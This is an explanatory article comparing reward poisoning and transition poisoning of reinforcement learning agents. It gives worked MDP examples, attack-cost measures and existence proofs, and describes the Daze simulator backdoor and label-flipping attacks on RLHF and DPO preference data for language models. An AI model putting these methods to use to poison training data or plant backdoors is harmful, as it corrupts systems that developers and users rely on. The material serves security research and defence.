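# Reward poisoning versus transition poisoning in Markov decision processes

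## What does it mean to poison the rewards or the transitions of a Markov decision process?

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of sequential decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. At each step, the process is in some state, and the decision maker chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. The process then moves to the next state with a probability that depends on the current state and the action. Operations researchers developed the model in the 1950s, and economists, ecologists and telecommunications engineers now use it. It is also the standard setting for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards which actions to take.

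An attacker who can tamper with an agent's training can steer the agent towards behaviour the attacker chooses. In an MDP, reward poisoning changes the rewards the agent trains on, while transition poisoning changes either the probabilities with which actions lead to new states or the new states in the training data. Most published attacks change the rewards, and a common claim is that rewards are easier to manipulate. "Easier" could mean that an attacker can reach them more easily, that an attack on them always exists, that such an attack takes less computation to find, that each unit of change takes fewer resources, or that the attack is harder to defend against. These are separate claims, and the evidence doesn't support all of them.

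### The model and its two terms

An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s,a) that gives the reward for taking action a in state s, and transition probabilities P(s,a,s′), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γ^t, so with γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

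A policy is a rule that gives the action to take in each state. The value V(s) of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards. The Q-value Q(s,a) is the same sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The Bellman equation ties the two together:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s,a,s′) V(s′)

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. A policy is optimal if no action in any state has a higher Q-value than the one the policy picks there.

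Reward poisoning changes the R(s,a) term, and transition poisoning changes the sum over next states. The probabilities enter that sum only as weights on the values of next states, so if every next state had the same value, changing the probabilities would not change Q(s,a). How much an attacker can change Q(s,a) through the transitions depends on the span of the value function, which is the value of the best state minus the value of the worst.

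In a small example, the agent starts in a state D, which it visits only once, and chooses between actions x and y. Both actions give a reward of 0. Each leads to one of two states, H (high) or L (low), where the process stays forever. The reward at every later step is 1 in H and 0 in L. The discount factor is 0.9.

| Action in D | Reward | Chance of H | Chance of L | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
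| x | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 7.2 |
| y | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 5.4 |

The value of H is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the value of L is 0. The Bellman equation then gives Q(D,x) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0) = 7.2 and Q(D,y) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) = 5.4. The agent picks x because its value is higher by 1.8. The attacker wants the agent to pick y, and can try to make it do so by changing the actions' rewards or their transition probabilities.

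### Poisoning and deception

Poisoning happens while the agent is still learning and changes the policy it learns, whereas an attack on a trained agent does not change the policy. Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, illustrate the difference with the video game Pong. At test time, an attacker alters some pixels on the screen so that the agent's input corresponds to a different state, and the agent moves its paddle down instead of up. Once the altered pixels are removed, the agent plays as before. A poisoned agent can still do what the attacker wants when its inputs after training are clean.

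The US standards agency NIST (2025) makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, with poisoning attacks at the training stage and evasion attacks at deployment. Backdoor attacks involve both stages. During training, the attacker implants a policy that behaves normally until a trigger appears, such as a sticker in the scene. The attacker must then supply the trigger after deployment. According to the tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), any ordinary poisoning technique can be used for the training stage.

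The comparison between reward and transition poisoning applies only during training, because a deployed agent with a fixed policy chooses its actions from states alone, so false rewards would not affect its behavior. Changing rewards during training is not always an attack. Engineers use reward shaping to help an agent reach the same optimal policy faster, whereas an attacker, as Ma and colleagues point out, aims for a different policy.

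### Three kinds of victim

How poisoned rewards or transitions reach the agent depends on how it finds its policy. In the simplest case, the agent does no learning. The attacker replaces the complete model, R and P, with a poisoned one, and the agent computes the best policy for the poisoned model. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) calls this the offline setting, although "offline reinforcement learning" usually means learning from a fixed dataset.

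An agent that learns from a fixed dataset starts with records (s, a, r, s′), which give a state, the action taken, the reward received and the next state. The learner that Ma and colleagues attack uses these records to estimate a model. It estimates P(s,a,s′) as the share of records for (s,a) that end in s′ and R(s,a) as the average reward in those records, then plans as if both estimates were true. Suppose the dataset holds 100 records of action x in state D, 80 of which end in H. An attacker who changes the next state from H to L in ten of them lowers the estimated chance of reaching H from 0.8 to 0.7. An attacker who adds 10 to the reward in one of these records raises the estimate of R(D,x) by 0.1.

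An agent that learns online starts without knowing R or P. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward and a next state, and adjusts its behavior, so the attacker has to interfere continually. In the attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker first works out a poisoned MDP in which the target policy is best, then draws the agent's rewards and next states from that MDP instead of the real one. The attacker doesn't need to know which learning algorithm the agent runs, as long as the algorithm's regret (the reward it loses over time by not following the best policy from the start) grows more slowly than the number of steps. Such an agent will come to follow the target policy almost all the time, because that policy is the best one for the data it gets.

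The tutorial calls this open-loop control because the attacker ignores the agent's current estimates. A closed-loop attacker, who can read the agent's table of Q-values and adapt to it, can be much faster. According to the tutorial, when the target policy differs from the agent's default in only a few states, the number of rounds a closed-loop attack needs grows polynomially with the number of states, while an open-loop attack may need exponentially many. However, the closed-loop attacker needs access to the agent's internals, and the poisoned rewards change over time and may be easier to notice.

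Threat models also differ in what the attacker knows about the environment. Rakhsha and colleagues assume full knowledge of the true R and P, which they describe as standard in this literature. Without it, the attacker cannot tell how much worse the target policy is than the alternatives, or which change would make it better than them. In one remedy from the tutorial, the attacker first forces the agent to explore widely, for instance by feeding it coin-flip rewards, and learns the environment by watching it.

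### Changing the world or changing the record

Poisoning a reward changes the number the agent receives. Poisoning a transition can change either the state the agent actually moves to or only the next state recorded in its data.

In the online attack of Rakhsha and colleagues, the attacker changes the environment itself. The next state is drawn from the altered probabilities, and the agent continues from there. Their earlier conference paper, *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020), gives cases where transitions are more natural to manipulate than rewards. In inventory management, supply and demand control the transitions, so anyone who can shift demand can shift P. For a conversational agent, the state is the history of the conversation, and part of that history comes from the other party.

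Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, leave the environment alone. Their attacker sits between environment and agent and edits the record on its way to training. When the process moves from s to s′ under action a, the attacker draws a substitute state at random from those that a can reach from s, and swaps it in with probability δ. The agent then trains on the transition probabilities

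(1 − δ) · P(s,a,s′) + δ · (1/n)

for each reachable state s′, where n is the number of reachable states. In the example, action x can reach H and L, so δ = 0.5 gives an apparent chance of H of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The attacker needs to know which states are reachable but not how likely they are, and no single falsified record shows an impossible move. The scheme is crude all the same. It has one dial per state-action pair, and the dial can only push the probabilities towards uniform.

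When an agent learns from a fixed dataset, an attacker can only change the recorded data. In *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*, Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) call changes to the recorded next state "dynamics corruption". Their random version adds noise on the scale of one standard deviation to the next state in 30% of the records. A targeted attack instead chooses which states to falsify according to their value, so results about one kind of attack need not carry over to the other.

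McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, separate the possibilities more finely by following a single time step and asking what each intervention affects:

- A state attack changes the true state of the environment, and the observation, the reward and the next state all follow from the changed state.
- An observation attack changes only what the agent perceives, and so affects the world only through the action the agent then picks.
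- An action attack replaces the agent's action before the environment carries it out, which changes both the reward and the next state.
- A reward attack changes the number the agent receives and nothing else in that step.

Action attacks, or action manipulation, can also distort what the agent learns about transitions. If the attacker secretly replaces x with y every time the agent chooses x in state D, the agent sees x lead to H only 60% of the time. The environment's own probabilities are unchanged, but the agent's estimate for x is wrong in the same way as after transition poisoning. The attacker is more restricted, though, because it can only cause outcomes that some available action already produces. If x and y are the only actions, the attacker can't make x appear to lead to H less than 60% of the time.

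### The attacker's goal

In most of this work, the attacker wants the agent to adopt a target policy. Ma and colleagues require the target action's Q-value in every state to exceed that of every other action by at least a margin ε > 0. In the example, this means Q(D,y) ≥ Q(D,x) + ε after the attack. Q(D,y) starts 1.8 below Q(D,x), so the attacker has to raise it by at least 1.8 + ε relative to Q(D,x).

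The margin rules out ties, which the agent might break in favor of x. If the attacker required only that y be strictly better than x, there might also be no smallest attack, since for any successful attack a slightly smaller one could succeed too.

Papers apply the margin to different quantities. Rakhsha and colleagues apply it to a score for the whole policy, which in the discounted case is (1 − γ) times the policy's expected discounted reward from the start, partly because the same score, with γ = 1, also covers agents that maximise average reward per step. In the example, the policy that picks x scores 0.72 and the policy that picks y scores 0.54. A margin of 0.1 on scores is therefore a margin of 1 on Q-values at D, so comparing the two kinds of margin requires converting one to the other. The target policy must beat every other policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with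 the number of states, but Rakhsha and colleagues prove that it suffices to beat those that differ from the target in a single state.

An online learner may never settle on a fixed policy, so the attacker counts how often it deviates from the target policy. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) calls an environment attackable if the attacker can get the agent to follow the target policy in all but a vanishing share of training episodes, at a total attack cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. Some attackers have no specific target policy and just want the agent to do badly. The tutorial treats this as the same problem with a larger target that includes every policy whose value falls below some threshold.

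### What an attack costs

Attack cost is the total size of the attacker's changes, which can be measured in several ways. It is a proxy for the attacker's effort and risk of detection.

The basic measure of reward poisoning at a state-action pair is the absolute change, |R̂(s,a) − R(s,a)|, where the hat marks the poisoned quantity. For transitions, it is the sum of absolute changes over next states, Σ |P̂(s,a,s′) − P(s,a,s′)|. Because probabilities must add up to 1, any probability the attacker takes from one next state must go to others, so moving probability mass m adds up to a change of 2m. For example, if the attacker changes the next-state probabilities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.7 and 0.3, the mass moved is 0.1 and the sum is 0.2. The transition measure is therefore at most 2 for any state-action pair, while a reward change has no upper limit unless the setting imposes one.

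To measure a joint attack, which changes both rewards and transitions, Rakhsha and colleagues multiply the reward change at each state-action pair by a weight C_r and the transition change by a weight C_p, then add the two. They combine the results across state-action pairs with a norm, which can be their sum, the largest of them, or something in between. The largest is the usual choice against an agent that plans from a given model. The running total over time is more relevant against an online learner, because every step where the attacker has to alter the feedback adds to it.

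That running total gives online attackers a reason to leave the target actions alone. Once the attack has worked, the agent takes those actions nearly all the time, so any falsified reward or transition attached to them would keep adding to the total. An attack that falsifies only the rewards or transitions of other actions is called a non-target-only attack. In the example, it would change what happens under x and leave y as it is. The total then grows only when the agent takes a non-target action, which a competent learner does less and less. For a fixed dataset, Ma and colleagues instead measure the change across all the recorded rewards, so shifting the average for an action that appears in thousands of records generally requires a larger total change than shifting it for one that appears twice.

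The reward measure and the transition measure have different units. If H gave a reward of 100 per step instead of 1, every Q-value in the example would be a hundred times larger and the agent would still pick x. Moving 0.1 of probability would still count as a change of 0.2, but the reward change needed to close the gap between x and y would be a hundred times larger. Any claim that one kind of poisoning takes a smaller change than the other therefore depends on the scale of the rewards and on the relative weights set by C_r and C_p.

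## Why do most published attacks change rewards?

### The size of the imbalance

Rakhsha and colleagues' 2020 conference paper cited four earlier works on poisoning reinforcement learning, all of which changed rewards but not transitions: Zhang and Parkes (2008), Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), Ma and colleagues (2019), and Huang and Zhu (2019). The journal version added a fifth that also changed rewards but not transitions, *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* by Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020). Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Environment Poisoning*, also found that training-time attacks mostly manipulated rewards. However, both groups were proposing transition attacks, so they had a reason to stress how few existed.

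A survey that sorts attacks by target is a better check. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tabulate 24 papers, some of them under more than one target:

| Target | Papers | Papers marked as training-time |
|---|---|---|
| State | 14 | 9 |
| Reward | 8 | 8 |
| Action | 6 | 6 |
| Learned model | 4 | 4 |

Wu and colleagues classify attacks on transitions as state attacks. Going by their descriptions, three of the nine training-time papers in that category describe attacks that change how the environment responds to actions. These are by Xu and colleagues, Rakhsha and colleagues, and Bector and colleagues, whose attack steers a group of agents. One of the eight reward papers is about helping agents learn from sparse rewards and contains no attack. The survey therefore includes seven papers on reward attacks and three on transition attacks,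 with one paper counted in both groups. This ratio is rough because the sample is small and Wu and colleagues chose it.

Rewards are the main target only among poisoning attacks. Wu and colleagues find that, across all kinds of attack, most perturb the state, often by altering what a trained agent observes. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* (2021) describes the field the same way. Five of the fourteen papers on state attacks in the table cover only attacks made after training, when changing the rewards would have no effect.

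The count also depends on whether attacks on actions qualify as transition attacks. *Disturbing Reinforcement Learning Agents with Corrupted Rewards* lists three points of attack (the perceived state, the chosen action and the reward), and *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) lists four (state, action, reward and model). Neither has a category for transitions, although *New Challenges in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has one for the environment. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which any attack that changes the agent's actions or the environment's state alters the transition function. By that definition, four of the table's six papers on actions count as transition attacks, which raises the transition total from three to seven, equal to the reward total.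 The other two papers on actions are about copying a trained agent's policy and don't involve changing its actions.

### Who can reach the rewards

The most common explanation for the focus on rewards is that they are easier for attackers to access. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues note that many modern systems take their rewards from human feedback or interaction data, which people can manipulate strategically. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) gives the example of a recommender system whose reward is a user's click. An attacker can block a real click before the agent receives it, or create a fake one. But in the same paper, the attacker can also raise a teenager's recorded age, which changes the state, or add a fake item to the list of recommendations, which changes the action. Faking a click may take only an account, while changing someone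 else's recorded age takes access to the database. The paper itself claims only that feasibility varies with the scenario.

Xu and colleagues argue that reward poisoning usually requires more access than transition poisoning. To change a reward, the attacker needs access to what the agent perceives or remembers, and the agent may compute the reward privately. In one of their examples, a man named Phil is preparing breakfast, and how rewarding he finds an action depends on his hunger and mood, which nobody else can set. A robot may likewise calculate its reward from embedded sensors that its customers can't open. An outsider can still change the robot's surroundings, and therefore what happens when it acts. Rakhsha and colleagues agree that if the agent derives its reward from the current state, the attacker can only poison transitions.

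The transition attack that Xu and colleagues propose doesn't require the ability to change rewards, but the attacker must control some part of the environment and observe the agent. The attacker adjusts the environment, lets the agent train for a while, checks its new policy, and repeats. In the basic version, the attacker knows the agent's learning algorithm and can read its policy. In a second version, the attacker can read the policy but doesn't know the algorithm. In a third, the attacker only watches the agent's behavior and trains a model to imitate it.

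Whether a malicious simulator can poison rewards depends on where the reward is computed. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues give an untrusted simulator as a practical case of reward poisoning. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out that MuJoCo and PyBullet, two common robotics simulators, receive an action and return only the next state, and the user's own code computes the reward. A malicious developer of such a simulator can neither change nor see the rewards. Earlier backdoor attacks needed at least one of these abilities, and usually both. Other simulation packages return the reward along with the state, so the two papers can both be right.

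Rathbun and colleagues built an attack called Daze for attackers who have no access to the rewards. The simulator sometimes adds a trigger to the state it returns, such as a few altered pixels. If the agent then takes the attacker's target action, the simulator carries out the action the agent would have chosen without the trigger. After any other action, it carries out random actions for several steps. Random actions are worse than sensible ones in almost any task, so the agent learns to take the target action whenever it sees the trigger.

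The example from the previous section, where the agent chooses x or y in state D, shows why this works. Suppose the trigger appears in D and the target action is y. If the agent picks y, the simulator executes x, the action the agent would normally choose, and the expected return is 7.2. If the agent picks x, the simulator executes x or y at random, and the expected return is (7.2 + 5.4)/2 = 6.3. Picking y in the triggered state is therefore better by 0.9, although every reward is genuine. Daze also leaves the simulated physics unchanged. It only changes which action the simulator executes, so it is a form of action manipulation, which distorts the transitions the agent learns from.

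Other applications expose the transitions more directly. In inventory management, a company can calculate its profits from its own books, but its customers control demand. In autonomous driving, according to *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an attacker may be unable to reach the car's sensors and so have to alter its surroundings. Conversational agents expose both transitions and rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. Twitter users corrupted it within a few hours. Each message extended the conversation and also served as feedback, so the users poisoned both.

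Attackers therefore have easier access to rewards in some applications and to transitions in others. Access also can't have constrained researchers much. The reward-poisoning experiments in Wu and colleagues' table use Atari games, grid worlds, simulated robots, recorded datasets and text generation, and a researcher can change any part of these.

### A single number is easier to change

Zhang and colleagues describe an attacker that changes the reward r at each step to r + δ. Unless the setting limits rewards, any value of δ gives a valid reward. A false next state has to meet more conditions. It must be something the agent can process, which in an Atari game means a whole image, and the action should plausibly lead to it.

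A falsified next state should also agree with the record that follows. Suppose the agent takes x in D and the process moves to H, but the attacker records the new state as L. The next record then starts in H and shows a reward of 1, although the previous record ended in L, where the reward is always 0. Anyone who compares consecutive records can find the mismatch. The attacker can hide it by falsifying the later records as well, or can rely on the learner to shuffle its records. An attacker who changes the environment itself avoids the problem, but has to control something like customer demand or road conditions.

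A newer line of work targets agents that learn a model of the environment's transitions and plan with it. According to *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026), small changes to such a model can propagate over the planning horizon and become large errors in long-term decisions. Falsifying next states is therefore worth the extra effort against these agents. The paper assumes that the attacker can influence only the training data, and describes this as more realistic than letting the attacker edit the model's parameters or the learning algorithm.

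Reward attacks are also easier to analyze. Rakhsha and colleagues express finding the smallest successful reward change as a convex optimization problem that always has a solution, whereas they found transition attacks much harder to optimize and not always possible. This probably explains the focus on rewards in published work better than access does. Researchers can more easily prove that a reward attack succeeds, or bound the size of the change it needs, even if a real attacker would find the transitions easier to reach.

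### Bandits and policy teaching

Some of the focus on rewards comes from earlier research on bandit problems. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among several actions and receives a reward for each choice, as when a website picks which advertisement to show. A bandit is an MDP with a single state. Every action leads back to that state, so the span of the value function is zero and an attacker gains nothing by changing transitions.

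Jun and colleagues (2018) and Liu and Shroff (2019) published poisoning attacks on bandits. Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a user's profile, before each choice. *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes these attacks, and later ones on small MDPs, as simpler cases that preceded its own attack on deep reinforcement learning. The theory also carried over from bandits. When an episode lasts a single step, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues' test for whether an environment is attackable reduces to a condition that Wang and colleagues proved for linear bandits in 2022.

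Bandits don't explain why the earliest papers changed rewards, though, because Zhang and Parkes published ten years before the first of these bandit attacks. They studied policy teaching, in which an interested party offers an agent incentives to adopt a policy the party prefers. The incentives are added to the reward, so the method changes rewards. Rakhsha and colleagues note that poisoning is mathematically the same problem as teaching, with the attacker as the teacher. When researchers turned to attacks, they already had a well-defined problem that involved changing rewards.

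Researchers had also studied teaching through transitions. Xu and colleagues developed their attack from Behaviour Cultivation, an earlier method that induces an agent to learn a desired behavior with the smallest possible changes to the environment's transitions. The agent pursues its own rewards and isn't trying to learn that behavior, so the method is as close to an attack as Zhang and Parkes's is. Yet Rakhsha and colleagues' list of earlier work, which contains only reward attacks, includes Zhang and Parkes but not Behaviour Cultivation. The teaching literature offered starting points for both kinds of attack, but more researchers started from the work that changes rewards.

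### Robust planning worries about transitions

Researchers who try to protect agents from errors in their models have mostly started with transitions rather than rewards. In the field of robust MDPs, they look for policies that perform well even when the model is somewhat wrong. Rakhsha and colleagues cite two 2005 papers in this field, one by Garud Iyengar and the other, *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, by Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui.

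The formula for a state's value in this approach resembles the ordinary Bellman equation. In the version Wu and colleagues give, a policy that picks action a in state s has the value

V(s) = R(s,a) + γ · min Σ P_δ(s,a,s′) V(s′)

where the minimum runs over all the disturbances δ that the planner considers possible. The disturbance changes the transition probabilities and leaves R(s,a) alone, although Wu and colleagues say that in general it could affect rewards too.

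Planning with uncertain rewards needs much less theory than planning with uncertain transitions. If the planner knows each reward only to within 0.5, the worst case is that every reward is 0.5 lower than expected, so the planner can subtract 0.5 everywhere and solve an ordinary MDP. With uncertain transitions, the worst case depends on which next states are bad. Suppose action x leads to H with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The worst case is 0.7, which gives a Q-value of 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 6.3, but the planner must know that H is better than L to identify it. In a larger MDP, the values of the next states depend on the worst case elsewhere, so the planner has to work out the values and the worst case together.

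The two fields also have different reasons to doubt the model. Engineers usually write the reward function themselves but estimate the transition probabilities from limited data, so unintentional errors are more likely in the transitions. An attacker can poison even a reward function the engineers know exactly, if the rewards reach the agent through a channel the attacker can write to. The defenders' interest in transitions is therefore no evidence that attackers find them easier to change, although it does show that small transition errors can matter enough to justify a whole field.

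### Language models

In language model training, the rewards are more exposed to attack than the transitions. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the state is the text so far and the action is the next token, the new state is always the old text with that token added, so an attacker has no transition probabilities to change. But the reward often comes from people's judgments of the finished text, which an attacker may be able to supply or alter.

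In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train the model towards responses people prefer. The usual method first fits a reward model, which predicts people's preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips this step and trains on the comparisons directly. Theorists analyzing DPO often treat the prompt as the state and the entire response as a single action. This makes the problem a contextual bandit, which has no transitions.

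An attacker can add false comparisons or flip the labels on existing ones. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), by Andi Nika and colleagues, analyzes added comparisons. According to *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), by Yang, Xu and Lai, that analysis shows that the number an attacker must add grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Wu and colleagues describe RankPoison, which flips the labels on comparisons chosen to push the reward model towards a measurable property such as longer text.

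Yang and colleagues study how many labels an attacker must flip to install a target policy through DPO. They assume that each response has a fixed list of numerical features, and that the model's preference for it depends on a weighted sum of them. Training adjusts the weights. For one comparison between responses a and a′, the loss that training tries to reduce is

−log σ(o · β · m)

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The label o is +1 if people preferred a and −1 if they preferred a′. The number m measures how much more strongly the model favors a over a′ than it did before training, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to m.

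The gradient of the loss shows which way training pushes the weights. With Δψ for the features of a minus the features of a′, the gradient is −oβ · σ(−oβm) · Δψ with the true label and oβ · σ(oβm) · Δψ with the flipped one. Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, flipping the label changes the gradient by exactly

oβ · Δψ

Because the current weights enter only through m, which has dropped out, the attacker can calculate the effect of every possible flip before training begins. The attacker then needs to find a set of flips whose combined effect makes the gradient zero at the target policy, so that training settles there.

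Yang and colleagues scale the features so that Δψ has a length of at most 2, so one flip can shift the gradient by at most 2β. If the gradient at the target policy has length G before the attack, the attacker must flip at least G/(2β) labels. With G = 20 and β = 0.1, that is at least 100 labels. The number needed can be much higher, because the available flips may not shift the gradient in the right direction.

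Finding the right flips is hard because the attacker can only flip a label or leave it, whereas it could change a numerical reward by whatever amount it needed. There may be no combination of flips that works, and Yang and colleagues show that even deciding whether one exists is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. They propose two approximate methods and test them on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The first searches for a combination of whole flips, and its performance depends heavily on how much it penalizes invalid solutions, such as flipping a label twice. The second adds flips one at a time and does much better when their effects are less alike. The analysis covers only models with fixed features. In a general neural network, the effect of a flip changes during training, so the attacker can't calculate it once in advance.

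Attackers can easily reach preference data in many systems, but attacks on it lack some of the mathematical advantages of reward poisoning in an ordinary MDP.

Language models that use tools are also exposed to transition poisoning. When a model searches the web or runs a program, the result is added to its context, so the next state depends on something outside the model. If this happens during training, whoever controls the web page or program can influence the transitions.

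## Why can a reward attack always be found when a transition attack may not exist?

An attacker who can raise or lower rewards without limit can always make the target policy look best, but one who changes transition probabilities sometimes can't. Transition probabilities only determine how often the agent reaches each state, so no change to them will work if no state has enough reward to make up for what the target policy gives up. In 2019, Ma and colleagues proved that a reward attack always exists against an agent that learns from a fixed dataset. In their 2020 conference paper, Rakhsha and colleagues extended this result to agents that maximise average reward per step, and showed that a transition attack may not exist.

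### Both attacks on the small example

In the example from the first section, action x in state D is worth 7.2 and action y is worth 5.4. The attacker wants the agent to prefer y by a margin of 0.1, so the attack has to lower x's value by 1.9 relative to y's.

In a reward attack, the attacker cuts R(D,x) from 0 to −1.9, which lowers the value of x to 5.3. In a transition attack, the attacker makes x less likely to lead to H. If x leads to H with probability p, its value is 0.9 × 10 × p = 9p. This must be at most 5.3, so lowering p from 0.8 to about 0.589 is enough.

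Now suppose x also gives an immediate reward of 10. Even if x always led to L, it would be worth 10. Taking y gives no immediate reward and at most 1 at every later step, so y is worth at most 0.9 × 10 = 9. No transition attack can therefore make y look better than x. A reward attack still works, because x is now worth 17.2 and cutting its reward by 11.9 brings its value down to 5.3.

Between these two cases, the transition attacker gradually runs out of room:

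| Immediate reward for x | Reward attack | Transition attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut R(D,x) by 1.9 | Lower x's chance of H to 0.589 |
| 5 | Cut R(D,x) by 6.9 | Lower x's chance of H to 0.033 |
| 7 | Cut R(D,x) by 8.9 | Lower x's chance of H to 0 and raise y's from 0.6 to 0.789 |
| 10 | Cut R(D,x) by 11.9 | None exists |

Once x's immediate reward exceeds 5.3, changing where x leads isn't enough, and the attacker must also improve where y leads. Above 8.9, no transition attack works. The reward attack needs a larger cut in each successive row, but the attacker can always make that cut.

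The simplest case where no transition attack exists is when every action in every state gives the same reward c. Every policy is then worth c/(1 − γ) under any transition probabilities, so changing them cannot make the target policy better than the others. A reward attacker can cut the reward of every non-target action by 0.1, which gives the target policy a margin of exactly 0.1.

A transition attack may also not exist when the rewards are almost equal. A policy's average reward per step always lies between the lowest and highest rewards. If all rewards lie between 0.4 and 0.5, no transition attack can make the target policy's average exceed another policy's by more than 0.1.

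### Which policies the target has to beat

Rakhsha and colleagues' conference paper applies the margin ε to average reward and assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state. The target policy then only has to beat the policies that differ from it in a single state. With 100 states and two actions per state, that leaves 100 policies to check instead of about 10^30.

Suppose the target policy beats each neighbor by at least ε. Then changing its action in any one state doesn't improve it, which in an MDP is enough to make it optimal. Take a policy that differs from the target in five states. The target's average reward exceeds this policy's by a weighted sum of five gains, one for switching each state back to the target action. The sum is positive, so at least one of the gains must be positive. Switching that state back gives a policy that differs from the target in four states and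 has at least as high an average reward.

Repeating the step eventually gives a neighbor whose average reward is at least as high as that of the policy with five differences. The target's average reward is at least ε higher than this neighbor's, so it is also at least ε higher than that of the policy with five differences.

### Why a reward attack always exists

A policy's average reward is

ρ = Σ μ(s) · R(s, π(s))

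where μ(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s under policy π. If the attacker changes only the rewards, an agent that follows a given policy still visits the same states equally often. The attacker can therefore work out every μ(s) once, from the original environment, and treat it as a constant. Each comparison between the target and a neighbor becomes a linear inequality in the rewards, such as 0.6 · R₁ + 0.4 · R₂ ≥ 0.7 · R₃ + 0.3 · R₄ + ε.

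Linear inequalities make the problem convex, so any attack halfway between two successful attacks also succeeds. A standard solver can then improve an attack step by step without getting stuck at one that is better than nearby attacks but not the best overall.

Convexity doesn't guarantee that any solution exists, so Rakhsha and colleagues construct one. For each non-target action a in each state s, the attacker cuts the reward by

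χ(s,a) = (ρ′ − ρ + ε) / μ′(s)

or leaves it alone if this number is negative. Here ρ is the target policy's average reward, ρ′ is the average reward of the neighbor that takes a in s, and μ′(s) is the share of time that neighbor spends in s. Suppose the neighbor earns 0.05 more per step than the target, the margin is 0.1, and the neighbor spends a quarter of its time in s. The attacker has to lower the neighbor's average by 0.15. A cut in R(s,a) only counts in a quarter of the steps, so it has to be 0.15/0.25 = 0.6.

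These cuts don't interfere with each other. Among the target policy and all its neighbors, only one takes action a in state s, so cutting R(s,a) lowers only that policy's average reward. The attacker can therefore handle each neighbor separately. Every policy visits every state, so μ′(s) is never zero.

This recipe is usually not the cheapest attack. In the small example, the attacker could cut x by 0.95 and raise y by 0.95, which halves the largest single change. Rakhsha and colleagues' Theorem 1 puts limits on how much the attacker can save:

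(α/2) · max χ(s,a) ≤ cost ≤ ‖χ‖

The upper limit is the size of the change that the recipe makes to the rewards. In the lower limit, α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. It is 1 if every action in every state leads to the same distribution over next states, and 0 if two state-action pairs have no next state in common. In a deterministic environment α is usually 0, so the lower limit gives no information.

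#### The earlier result for recorded data

Ma and colleagues had already set up a convex problem of this kind for an agent that estimates its model from a fixed dataset. They work with discounted rewards and Q-values. The Bellman equation for an optimal policy takes the highest Q-value available in the next state, and a maximum isn't linear. But the attacker will make the target action the best one in every state, so the equation can use that action's Q-value instead. All the constraints are then linear in the recorded rewards, and Ma and colleagues prove that a solution exists for any target policy. They conclude that an attacker who can change rewards doesn't need to change states or actions.

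Ma and colleagues' first test has two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, so staying is worth 10 and moving is worth 9. The dataset contains one record for each state and action. The attacker wants the agent to always move, with a margin of 1. The best attack swaps the rewards, so that staying earns 0 and moving earns 1. This changes each of the four records by 1, so the total change, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes, is 2. Their general bounds on this total are 0.1 and 3.8 in this case.

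No transition attack could achieve the same thing. An agent that always moves receives 0 at every step, whichever state each move leads to, so every state has value 0 under the target policy. Staying once before returning to the target policy earns 1, so the target policy can't be optimal under any transitions, even though the rewards aren't all equal.

Ma and colleagues also attack a linear quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems with continuous states, but the guarantee is weaker there. The controller models its losses as a quadratic function of the state and the action, which it fits to the recorded rewards. The attacker can write any numbers into the data, but can only install a policy that is optimal for some quadratic loss of the permitted form. A reward attack is therefore guaranteed to exist only if the agent can represent the rewards the attacker needs.

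#### Choosing the Q-values first

The tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* gives a shorter proof for the discounted case. The attacker starts by choosing the Q-values it wants, for example 0.1 for the target action in every state and 0 for every other action. It then rearranges the Bellman equation to find the rewards that produce them:

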